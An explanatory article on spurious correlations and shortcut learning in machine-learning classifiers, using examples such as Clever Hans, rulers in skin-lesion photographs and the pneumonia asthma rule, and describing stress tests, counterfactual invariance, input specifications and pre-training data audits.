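# Spurious correlations in machine-learning models and how to audit what a decision rests on

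## What a spurious correlation is and how a model learns one

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "malignant" or "benign" to a photograph of a skin lesion. Developers collect correctly labeled examples, and a training procedure learns the rule from them by adjusting the program's internal numbers, called weights, to bring its outputs as close to the labels as it can. The rule can use anything in the input that helps match the labels, whether or not it has to do with the disease. For example, dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so rulers and cancers tend to appear together in photographs from their clinics, and a classifier can score well by detecting rulers.

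A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold in use. An attribute A is any property of an example that someone has recorded or could record, such as the hospital, the camera, the patient's age, or the presence of a ruler. If Y is the label, P(Y | A) is the probability of each label among the examples with a given value of A. The correlation between A and Y is spurious when P(Y | A) differs between training and use.

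Suppose a skin-lesion classifier is trained on photographs from a clinic that places a ruler beside only suspicious lesions, so P(malignant | ruler) is high. A second clinic buys the classifier, but its nurses photograph every lesion next to a ruler. There, P(malignant | ruler) is simply the proportion of all photographed lesions that are malignant. The rulers and cancers are the same in both clinics, but the second clinic doesn't have the measuring habit that linked them.

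P(Y | A) also changes when a disease becomes rarer, so a change in it does not by itself show that a correlation is spurious. Suppose an irregular border appears on 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones (invented figures). If half of all lesions are malignant, 80% of those with an irregular border are malignant. If only a tenth of all lesions are malignant, that figure drops to about 31%, although the border is as good a sign of malignancy as before. The ruler is different because P(A | Y), the chance of finding a ruler beside each kind of lesion, also changes. People still disagree about which attributes a model should ignore, and the answer depends partly on the model's purpose.

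In the definition given by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, the same attribute value occurs under more than one label, so a rule that predicts the label from the attribute alone must get some examples wrong. They group examples by label and attribute value, so malignant lesions without a ruler form one group. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It can be very low even when average accuracy is high, because the groups that contradict the correlation are usually small.

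People who say that a model "has a spurious correlation" may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that rulers and malignancy occur together in the training photographs, which anyone can check by counting, without the model. The second is that the trained model's output depends on the ruler. This dependence is called reliance, and a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on is called a shortcut. Establishing reliance requires experiments on the model, because a model may ignore a correlation in its training data. The third is that the reliance does harm, which depends on where the model is used. A model could rely on rulers for years without harm in a clinic whose doctors continued to measure only the suspicious lesions.

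### Clever Hans

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, compare today's models to Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions about arithmetic, spelling and the calendar, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. He often answered strangers correctly too, even when von Osten was absent. In September 1904, a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none.

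Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, rather than looking for fraud, and described his experiments in *Clever Hans* (1907). An experimenter held up a numbered card, sometimes after looking at it and sometimes without looking. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of the trials where the questioner knew it and in 8% of those where he did not. For sums, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total, and Hans mostly failed. Pfungst then put large blinkers on him. Hans gave 89% right answers when he could certainly see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. Pfungst had to class some trials as undecided because the horse strained so hard to see the questioner.

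Pfungst found the signal by watching the questioners. After asking a question, a person bent forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the person's head rose by a barely visible amount, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. Once Pfungst had learnt to make them on purpose, he could make Hans tap any number without asking a question.

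His work was an early input audit, a test of which parts of the input a decision depends on or could come to depend on. The commission had good evidence of honesty but none about what the horse relied on. More exhibitions would not have helped, because almost everyone who sets a horse a sum knows the answer, so the correlation between the questioner's posture and the right answer held for new questions and new questioners. In machine-learning terms, those were in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data. A questioner who does not know the answer supplies out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source or setting, and the two explanations of the horse's success predicted different results on those data.

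### Where the correlation in the data comes from

In their 2024 survey, Ye and colleagues describe selection as the usual cause of spurious correlations, meaning that the examples that enter a data set differ from the cases in the world. People photograph cows in pastures far more often than on beaches, so in pictures collected from the web, cows are correlated with grass. If a collection of skin lesion images takes its malignant cases from a cancer hospital and its benign ones from family doctors, the label is correlated with everything that differs between the two sources, including the lighting.

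In confounding, a common cause links a feature to the label. Age raises the chance of skin cancer and also wrinkles the skin around a lesion, so wrinkles predict malignancy without causing it. A larger or more careful sample from the same population will not remove this correlation, because it is real in that population. It weakens when a clinic for pensioners uses the model, because nearly everyone there has wrinkles.

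Spurious correlations can come from the equipment used to collect the data. Ye and colleagues mention pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals. The habits of annotators, the people who write or label the examples, can also create such correlations. For one widely used collection of sentence pairs, crowd workers had to write a sentence that contradicted a given one, and many used a negation such as "nobody". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that a model could often identify the relation between the two sentences from the worker's sentence alone.

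Some correlations arise only by chance in a small sample. Suppose a training set has 20 examples and 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no attributes, each with a 50% chance of being "yes" in any example. About six of the attributes will match the label in at least 16 of the 20 examples. With 200 examples, an irrelevant attribute will almost never match the label at least 80% of the time. Collecting more data therefore removes chance correlations, but it doesn't remove the one with the ruler, because new photographs from the same clinic will contain it too.

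### Two cues and an optimal rule

A correlation becomes a shortcut only if the model learns to rely on it during training. Models are ordinarily trained to minimise their average error over the training examples, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. As Ye and colleagues point out, this objective does not include the spurious attribute, so nothing in it discourages a model from using the attribute.

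A small invented example shows how far this goes. A training set contains cows and camels in equal numbers. The animal's shape matches the label in 90% of cases and the background matches it in 95%, independently of each other once the label is given. A background that points to "cow" multiplies the odds of a cow by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a shape that points to "cow" multiplies them by 0.90/0.10 = 9. Because the cues are independent given the label, the two factors multiply, and their logarithms add. Code each cue as +1 for cow and −1 for camel, and the best possible rule is

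score = 2.94 × background + 2.20 × shape,

where 2.94 is ln 19, 2.20 is ln 9, and a positive score means "cow". When the cues agree, the answer is obvious. When they conflict, the larger weight wins every time, and that is the background's.

| Which cue matches the label | Share in training | Share once the background is uninformative | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 45% | right |
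| Background only | 9.5% | 5% | right |
| Shape only | 4.5% | 45% | wrong |
| Neither | 0.5% | 5% | wrong |

The model is right in 95% of training cases but only 50% of cases where the background no longer predicts the label, which is no better than guessing. A model that used shape alone would be right 90% of the time in both settings.

The training procedure is working correctly here. In the 14% of training cases where the cues conflict, the background is right about twice as often as the shape, so following the background gives the highest score on such data. Training on ten times as many photographs from the same source would only make the estimated weights more precise. The reliance isn't always harmful, either. The model's accuracy in use equals the share of cases in which the background indicates the correct label. The shortcut adds five percentage points of accuracy while that share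 stays at 95%, and it reduces accuracy only if the share falls below 90%.

A modest change in how someone collects the photographs changes the weights only slightly, but it can reverse the model's decisions when background and shape conflict. Had the background matched the label in 85% of the training cases, its weight would have been ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and the shape would have decided every conflict. Checking accuracy by group on the training set shows the problem, because the model is right 95% of the time on average but 0% of the time on animals in the wrong scenery.

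### Simplicity bias

In that calculation, the model relies on the background because it predicts the label better. Neural networks also tend to rely on features that are merely easier to learn, which is called simplicity bias. Ye and colleagues describe it as a tendency to learn less complex patterns, such as a background, over more intricate ones, such as the object itself, even when all the features predict the label equally well.

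In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on images that each combined two small pictures. One class had a handwritten zero above a car, and the other had a handwritten one above a truck. Each picture predicted the label perfectly, so a network could use the digit, the vehicle or both. After training, the researchers randomly replaced the digits in the test images, so that they no longer had any relation to the label, and accuracy fell to about 50%. When they replaced the vehicles instead, accuracy stayed close to 100%. The networks relied on the digit and hardly at all on the vehicle, although similar networks learn to tell cars from trucks well enough when the picture contains nothing easier.

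The result is stark partly because a zero and a one are about as easy to tell apart as images get. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues generated data with two features and varied separately how well each predicted the label and how easily a model could extract it. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs as in the cow and camel rule, stayed fairly close to the best trade-off between the features. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a model rely too much on the easier feature at the expense of the more predictive one. So a network might well follow the background even in a data set where shape predicted the label somewhat better, and the two-cue calculation probably understates the problem.

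The training procedure also affects which patterns a model learns. Ye and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that adjusting the weights in large steps tends to produce simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and memorise individual cases. They also list the network's design as one reason models learn spurious correlations, because its built-in assumptions can happen to match the spurious pattern.

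### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

If the background and the shape each predict the label correctly 90% of the time in the cow and camel example, the two weights are equal. When the cues conflict, a model could follow the background, follow the shape, or choose between them at random. All three models score 90% on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that the developer keeps back from training as a check. The developer can't tell the models apart by this score, and accidents of training determine which one the developer gets.

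In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained copies of the same model and changed only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the average dropped to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Chance in the choice of test images would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The lower average is ordinary fragility, but the spread is harder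 for a developer to deal with because the ImageNet scores gave no useful warning of which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

Language models can diverge much further. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words although the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some copies had evidently learnt to treat shared words as proof, while others had done so only in part.

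These are all stress tests, which evaluate a model on cases chosen to expose a particular weakness rather than on a random held-out sample. D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three kinds.

A stratified test splits the test set by an attribute and compares a model's performance on each part. In one study of models that diagnose skin conditions from photographs, the test showed that copies with near-identical overall accuracy differed in how well they performed across skin types. The test needs no new images, but it needs a record of the attribute.

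A shifted test uses data from a different distribution. The pixelated photographs are one example. Another test used copies of a model that grades eye disease from pictures of the retina. The copies gave similar results on familiar cameras, but their results varied more on a type of camera absent from training. A shifted test comes closest to the conditions of use, but a new camera changes many things at once, so a drop in accuracy does not identify the feature responsible.

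A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in one respect. D'Amour and colleagues took a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records and changed the recorded times of patients' lab tests. The time of a blood draw reflects the ward's routine more than the state of the patient's kidneys, yet some predictions flipped, and the number that flipped depended on the random seed. This is the most informative of the three kinds of test about whether a model relies on a particular feature, provided a hospital could plausibly produce the altered record.

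Underspecification and simplicity bias can both hold if simplicity bias rules out the hard features but leaves several that are about equally easy to learn, and chance determines which of those the model uses. If training always settled on the single easiest feature, the seed would hardly matter. For someone approving a model, this means that an audit covers only one particular set of weights. If the developer trains the model again next month, even with the same data and code, the new copy needs its own audit.

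### Texture and shape

Surface texture is the best-known candidate for a shortcut in image recognition. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) scan an image with small filters, a design that favours local detail. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made the case in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), using pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50, a CNN, about 22%.

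Seven years later, the preference has weakened in some models but persists in most. In September 2026, *iScience* published a study from Biyu He's group at New York University, with Mugihiko Kato as first author, that compared people with more than 200 networks of varied designs and training methods. The group altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, turning some into solid black silhouettes, some into patches of texture without an outline, and some into many small copies of the object, which keep its inner detail but destroy its overall form. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Models trained on both images and text came closer to human scores overall, but lost that advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only cue. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen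 von Formen* gives the fullest press account.

In a follow-up, the group filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the cat or the butterfly, but most networks classified the images as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail", "nematode" or something like a window grille. Those answers closely resemble ImageNet categories, and they had some basis in the image, since a cat filled with crosses does contain a grid. The experiment tests whether a network's classification follows the overall shape or the local pattern when an image contains both, and most networks followed the local pattern.

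*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) seems to contradict the findings of Geirhos and colleagues. Its experiments remove one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. With texture smoothed away, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original performance. When the image was cut into a three-by-three grid and the tiles were shuffled, which breaks up the global shape, it kept 83%. A six-by-six shuffle also destroys local shape, and the network then kept 28% of its performance, while people kept 76% of theirs.

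Removal and conflict tests measure different things, however, and the cow and camel model shows how one rule can produce different results on the two tests. If an auditor blanks out the background, the model relies on shape alone and scores 90%, which is 95% of its original accuracy. By the removal test, the background matters little. Yet when background and shape conflict, the model always follows the background, so an auditor needs to run both tests.

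The 28% figure also suggests that "texture" was too narrow a word. Networks seem to depend on small pieces of contour as much as on surface, and to make little use of how the pieces fit together. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, similarly found that rearranging the parts of animal silhouettes while keeping the local features hampered people but made little difference to networks. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, found that 50 people recognised objects accurately from few pieces of contour. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, report that most of the 1,038 networks they compared did only slightly better than chance with fragmented outlines. More training data helped, though, and Lonnqvist and colleagues report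 that models trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human performance.

Researchers disagree about whether the texture bias is permanent. Kayyam (2026), in the position paper *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will stay texture-biased whatever data they are trained on, because the cause is their architecture. There is good evidence against the strong version of this claim. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training scheme that imitates how human sight develops from infancy. The scheme raised the share of shape-based decisions from 0.34 in the control model to 0.90, close to young children's 0.88. Training can evidently shift the preference a long way, at least on the cue-conflict test. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the *iScience*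 result as a structural defect rather than a data problem, but also reports the study's leading hypothesis, which is that standard training on large image collections reinforces the bias.

Some current systems can recognise objects from bare outlines. In tests that University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes, AI tools recognised the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear, but struggled to match blob-like shapes or separate overlapping ones. Inside Government (2026) names the tools as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A banana and a bear are easy cases, though, and two pictures are weak evidence against 240. Silhouettes are also a narrow test of shape recognition. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, especially from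 unusual angles, and that many earlier experiments looked only at the external contour.

A model that prefers texture relies on it, but that reliance is a shortcut only where the link between texture and label can change. This is a serious risk for a camera that must find pedestrians in fog, because fog blurs surfaces and leaves outlines. In a photograph of a skin lesion, by contrast, the texture may be part of the diagnosis.

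## Writing down which inputs a decision may rest on

Dermatologists have to judge whether skin texture is a proper sign of cancer, because no experiment on a classifier can answer that. An experiment can show that a classifier relies on texture, a ruler or the patient's age, but someone must decide beforehand which of these it may use. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that the classifier relies on one of them has no grounds for calling this a fault, and the developer can always justify it afterwards.

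### Four meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers, analysed 65 of them closely, and found that machine-learning researchers usually apply the word instead to a cue that is irrelevant to the task, that fails to generalise, that a human would not use, or that does harm when used. All four descriptions fit the metal tokens in chest X-rays that some pneumonia classifiers relied on. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from it, and the resulting errors could hurt patients.

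Each objection requires a different decision before anyone can test for it.

| Objection to a cue | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the task | What exactly the task is |
| Fails to generalise | Which patients, places and equipment the model will meet |
| Unlike human reasoning | Which human judgement to imitate, and how people make it |
| Harmful | Which harms count |

Deciding which inputs a model may rely on is harder than it looks. No correlation holds in every conceivable data set, so saying that one "generalises" means little until someone names the conditions under which it must hold. It is also odd to require a model to reason like a human if its developer hopes it will outperform doctors.

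The objections can also conflict. Bell and Wang discuss programs that detect abusive comments online. Minority groups receive a great deal of abuse, so a word such as "lesbian" is a stable predictor of it. A filter that relies on such words generalises well enough, but it also penalises people who are only describing themselves. A model that faithfully imitated human recruiters when screening job applications would also copy their prejudices.

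A change in P(Y | A) between training and use corresponds to only one of the four objections, the failure to generalise. An organisation may have good reason to forbid an input even if its correlation with the label never changes, so sorting inputs into allowed, forbidden and contested is more useful than sorting them into genuine and spurious.

### The asthma rule

A medically relevant input can also cause trouble. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC here is the chance that a model gives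 a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule described the data correctly. Doctors consider asthma a serious complication, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The 2015 paper states this explanation as fact. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors thought this was probably what had happened, and that asthmatics might also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner.

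If hospitals had followed the model, they might have sent asthmatics home and so withdrawn the treatment that made them low-risk. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, and that 20% of them would die at home (invented figures). For asthmatics, the records show only the 5% rate. A model that predicts 5% will therefore be accurate on held-out data, and at any other hospital that treats asthmatics the same way. Asthma would stop predicting low risk only when someone acted on the prediction and sent these patients home.

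The project chose logistic regression. That model had learnt the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it. They could not tell what other patterns of this kind the neural networks might contain. Caruana and colleagues later found similar patterns when they trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model, which matched or beat every other method they compared, also gave a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that early and aggressive care explains those patterns as well.

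The model's asthma effect is right for an insurer that wants to set aside money for patients who survive, because the insurer needs to know who survives under usual care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the error lay in the question the model was built to answer. The data could show how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but the admitting doctor needed to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The researchers who published the model in 1997 had stated their assumption that the two likelihoods would be similar for low-risk patients. That assumption failed for asthmatics. Tal (2023), in *Target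 specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, gives a similar explanation but defines the wanted quantity as the risk of death if all patients received the same care. A developer would still have to choose which care to specify.

For an admission decision, a history of asthma should raise the predicted risk, but the model lowered it. A list of forbidden inputs would not have prevented this, because nobody would put asthma on it. Caruana says that deleting the asthma column does not solve the problem either, because other columns, such as wheezing, can carry some of the same information, and no asthma term is left to correct. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a milder repair, setting the effect of asthma to zero, and calls it conservative because one might argue that the risk should go up. Lasko and colleagues object to any patching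 of weights by hand, because the repaired model still estimates everyone else's survival under hospital care.

### Counterfactual invariance

For a forbidden input, the expected response to a change is no response. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this requirement an exact form. Let f be the model, X its input and Z the forbidden attribute. X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had been left alone. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

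f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, in every case except a set of probability zero. If Z is the presence of a ruler, the same lesion must get the same output with the ruler and without it.

Clinics rarely photograph a lesion both ways. An auditor can create the missing picture by editing the existing one, or can look in ordinary data for a statistical pattern that every invariant model must show. Veitch and colleagues proved that the right pattern to look for depends on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

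In skin cancer, the disease produces the appearance of the lesion, so the label causes the input. Take an invented example in which 60% of lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, compared with 10% of those photographed without one. A model that ignores rulers classifies 80% of cancers and 10% of benign lesions as malignant. It therefore classifies 52% of the photographs with rulers as malignant and 17% of the others. An auditor who compared those two rates would wrongly conclude that the model relies on rulers. The correct comparison is within each label, where the rate is 80% for cancers and 10% for benign lesions, with or without a ruler. Formally, the output f(X) is independent of the ruler Z given the label Y, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

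Now take a model that reads product reviews and predicts whether shoppers will vote them helpful. Shoppers vote after reading, so the input causes the label. The model should judge a review's content and disregard its tone, Z. Suppose that book reviews tend to be warmer and that book buyers give helpful votes more freely. The type of product then confounds tone and votes. Here an invariant model must have the same distribution of outputs for warm and cold reviews overall, f(X) ⊥ Z. Comparing only the reviews with many votes would mislead the auditor. Book reviews can collect many votes with weaker content, so the warm reviews in this group would have weaker content on average, and a model that judged content alone would score them lower. If the link between tone and votes is purely spurious and comes instead from how the reviews were selected, the auditor should again compare outputs within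 each label.

The source of the labels can determine which causal structure applies. If the labels come from laboratory tests of tissue samples, the disease causes both the label and the photograph. If a dermatologist labels the photographs by looking at them, the photograph causes the label, and a ruler in the frame might influence it.

Veitch and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer picks the wrong signature. They trained versions of BERT on reviews in which the label causes the text, penalised each version for departing from one signature or the other, and then altered the test reviews. In one experiment they planted an artificial marker in common words such as "the". The matching penalty reduced the share of predictions that flipped when the marker changed to 1.4%. The mismatched penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and very strong versions of it ruined accuracy. In another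 experiment they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa, and the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap than it was with no penalty.

A model can show the right signature and still depend on the ruler. It could raise its score for some lesions when a ruler appears and lower it for others, so that the rates stay equal while individual patients' results change. The signature can also be absent when the model ignores rulers. If doctors place rulers mainly beside large, advanced cancers, the model will find more of those cancers because they are easier to recognise. Veitch and colleagues name this kind of dependence, in which a common cause links the attribute to the legitimate part of the input, as the main limitation of their theory. A failed comparison is therefore a reason to edit the ruler in or out of the image and check whether the score changes,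 but it does not prove on its own that the model uses the ruler.

### Stable cues that are not causes

Requiring a model to be invariant can make its predictions worse. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps other shoppers. A model that must be invariant to enthusiasm can't use that extra detail, even though it would improve predictions on every website. Veitch and colleagues prove that, in general, an invariant model excludes such information even when it is useful everywhere.

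One may object that forbidding non-causal cues throws away good evidence. Bell and Wang give the example of night-time brightness, which predicts the tides fairly well because the moon drives both. Lasko and colleagues make the same case for medicine, where a radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a pathologist asks where on the body a sample came from. They see no reason why a model shouldn't use such information if it can infer it from its input. They add that removing every unstable pattern from clinical data could be disastrous for performance, because such patterns are probably everywhere.

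The same paper provides part of the reply. Cues about the process of care depend on which tests a clinic orders, when, and on which machine, and Lasko and colleagues find it hard to see how any recorded clinical variable could be stable across sites. The problem appeared with the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, Homer Warner's 1961 program, which failed on data from elsewhere. The moon's effect on the tides is a poor comparison because, unlike the process of care, it cannot be changed by a hospital manager.

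Even a cue that holds everywhere might be useless. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) mentions factors in medical management that "may exist everywhere but undermine the clinical applicability of a model". If every clinic measured only suspicious lesions, a ruler in the image would predict cancer in all of them. But the doctor would have used the ruler because she was already suspicious, so a classifier that relied on it would repeat her suspicion as if it were a second opinion. A radiologist who reads the referral note can also be influenced by the doctor's suspicion, but she at least knows that she has read the note.

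The objection is right about some cues. A stable non-causal cue should be allowed if it gives the user new information and acting on the prediction won't break the correlation. The patient's age may well qualify in a clinic that sees people of all ages, but the ruler doesn't.

### The specification

The developer and the people who will use the model can settle these questions in a short document before the audit begins. It lists the allowed, forbidden and contested inputs, and whether the model's output should rise, fall or stay the same when each one changes. For each contested input, it also names the person who will decide and the evidence that would settle the question.

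The document also describes the operating conditions (including the clinics, patients and cameras) and the decision that will follow from the model's output. As the asthma case shows, the same response can be right for one decision and dangerous for another. The document should also state where the labels came from. Tal points out that Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed with skin cancer at a later stage, so reliable biopsy results can still under-represent their early cancers.

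A hypothetical classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. Its developer wants to sell it to clinics whose cameras and measuring habits differ, and writes the following entries.

| Input | Status | Expected response to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Border, colour and structure of the lesion | Allowed | The verdict may change; a more irregular border should not make "malignant" less likely |
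| Ruler | Forbidden | None |
| Camera type | Forbidden | None |
| Wrinkles and other signs of age | Contested | Undecided; auditors measure the response and dermatologists judge it |

The invented classifier must meet two requirements. First, the lower 95% confidence limit for the share of cancers it finds must be at least 75% in every group. Second, inserting a ruler into the photographs may change the rate of malignant verdicts by at most 2 percentage points more than a neutral edit does. These thresholds are illustrative, not clinical standards.

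Because of the confidence limit, the classifier has to find a larger share of the cancers in a small group than in a large one. It has to find 19 of 20, about 84 of 100, or about 780 of 1,000. A developer who wants an easier test must therefore collect more photographs of the rare cases, such as malignant lesions without a ruler. The test includes a neutral edit, such as pasting in a plain object of the same size as the ruler, because any alteration can slightly change a classifier's output. If the neutral edit shifts the rate by 1 point, the ruler is allowed to shift it by up to 3. For the camera, the example relies on the first mark, applied separately to the photographs from each camera type.

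The developer has to set these numbers before seeing any results. Someone who already knows that the classifier finds 72% of the cancers in one group can easily think of reasons why 70% is enough, or why that group hardly matters. Aircraft engineers work to a prescribed safety margin, but the developer has to choose one and justify it.

Pass marks can also leave gaps, so it helps to ask what kind of bad model would meet them. The ruler mark concerns a rate, so verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out, and an auditor should also count the individual flips. A program that called every photograph malignant would pass both marks, because it would find all the cancers and rulers would not affect its verdicts. A real specification would therefore also need a limit on false alarms.

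## Auditing the data before training

A forbidden input can become a shortcut only if it helps to predict the label and is detectable in the data the model receives. A developer can check for both before training the classifier, while collecting different photographs is still fairly cheap. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure called G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration designed for images, text and tables. It scores each recorded attribute on these two properties, which it calls utility and detectability. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut, so the auditor compares it with the specification and later tests it in the trained model.

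### Utility

Utility is how much information an attribute gives about the label. An auditor can calculate it from just a table of labels and attributes, without the images or a model. Suppose the invented skin-lesion classifier has 10,000 training photographs, with these counts.

| | Ruler | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Benign | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

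As before, 60% of the lesions with a ruler are malignant, compared with 10% of those without. The odds of cancer are 1,200 to 800 with a ruler and 800 to 7,200 without, so the odds ratio is 13.5.

Drenkow and colleagues measure utility as mutual information,

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. If a lesion is malignant with probability p, the entropy in bits is

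H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty.

In the invented data, a fifth of all lesions are malignant, so H(Y) is 0.72 bits. For photographs with a ruler, the uncertainty rises to 0.97 bits, because 60% is closer to an even chance than 20% is. For the 80% of photographs without a ruler, it drops to 0.47 bits. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.57 bits. The ruler's utility is the difference between 0.72 and 0.57, about 0.15 bits. A classifier that detected rulers and ignored the lesions would have an AUC of 0.75 on these data.

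Mutual information in bits is hard to compare between data sets, because a rare label leaves less uncertainty to remove. G-AUDIT therefore rescales it by the entropies and corrects for the score that an attribute with that many values would get by chance. A rescaled score of 1 means that the attribute determines the label. The ruler scores about 0.21 (0.15 divided by 0.72), since the chance correction is negligible for 10,000 photographs and a yes-or-no attribute.

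### Detectability

A patient's postcode may predict the diagnosis, but a classifier that receives only a photograph can't use it unless the postcode somehow affects the picture. Detectability is how well an attribute can be inferred from the input, and the auditor measures it by training a separate model for the purpose:

1. Divide the photographs into several parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train a model on the rest to predict the attribute, such as the camera type, from the photograph.
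3. Record the model's predictions for the fold set aside.
4. Repeat until every photograph has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
5. Calculate the mutual information between the true and the predicted values, MI(A; Â).

Cross-validation lets the whole data set count towards the score and prevents a network from scoring well by memorising which photographs came from which camera.

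A model can predict an attribute from the disease alone if the two are correlated. In the invented data, 60% of cancers and 10% of benign lesions have a ruler beside them. A model that recognised every cancer but could not detect rulers could predict "ruler" for every cancer and "no ruler" for every benign lesion, and be right about 8,400 of the 10,000 photographs. The auditor would conclude that rulers are detectable, although the model had only detected cancer. People can see rulers for themselves, but they often can't tell by eye whether a photograph reveals its camera or hospital, so the same mistake about those attributes would go unnoticed.

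When the disease causes the appearance of the lesion, the auditor conditions on the label by training one attribute model on the malignant lesions and another on the benign ones. All 2,000 cancers have the same diagnosis, so a model can't use it to predict which of them have rulers.

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), a predecessor of G-AUDIT, showed what happens when detectability isn't conditioned on the label. The researchers gave skin-lesion photographs an "invisible artifact", a made-up attribute that they assigned more often to malignant lesions without changing any pixels. Networks trained to predict this attribute did well above chance once its association with malignancy was reasonably strong. When the researchers conditioned on the label, its detectability became indistinguishable from zero.

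Conditioning could also hide real traces, so they added faint noise, unrelated to the label, to some photographs. When the networks detected the noise perfectly, its conditional score was at least 0.997 out of 1. With much weaker noise, the networks still reached an AUC of 0.71, but the conditional score was only 0.05. A conditional score close to zero therefore does not rule out a trace that a network detects fairly often.

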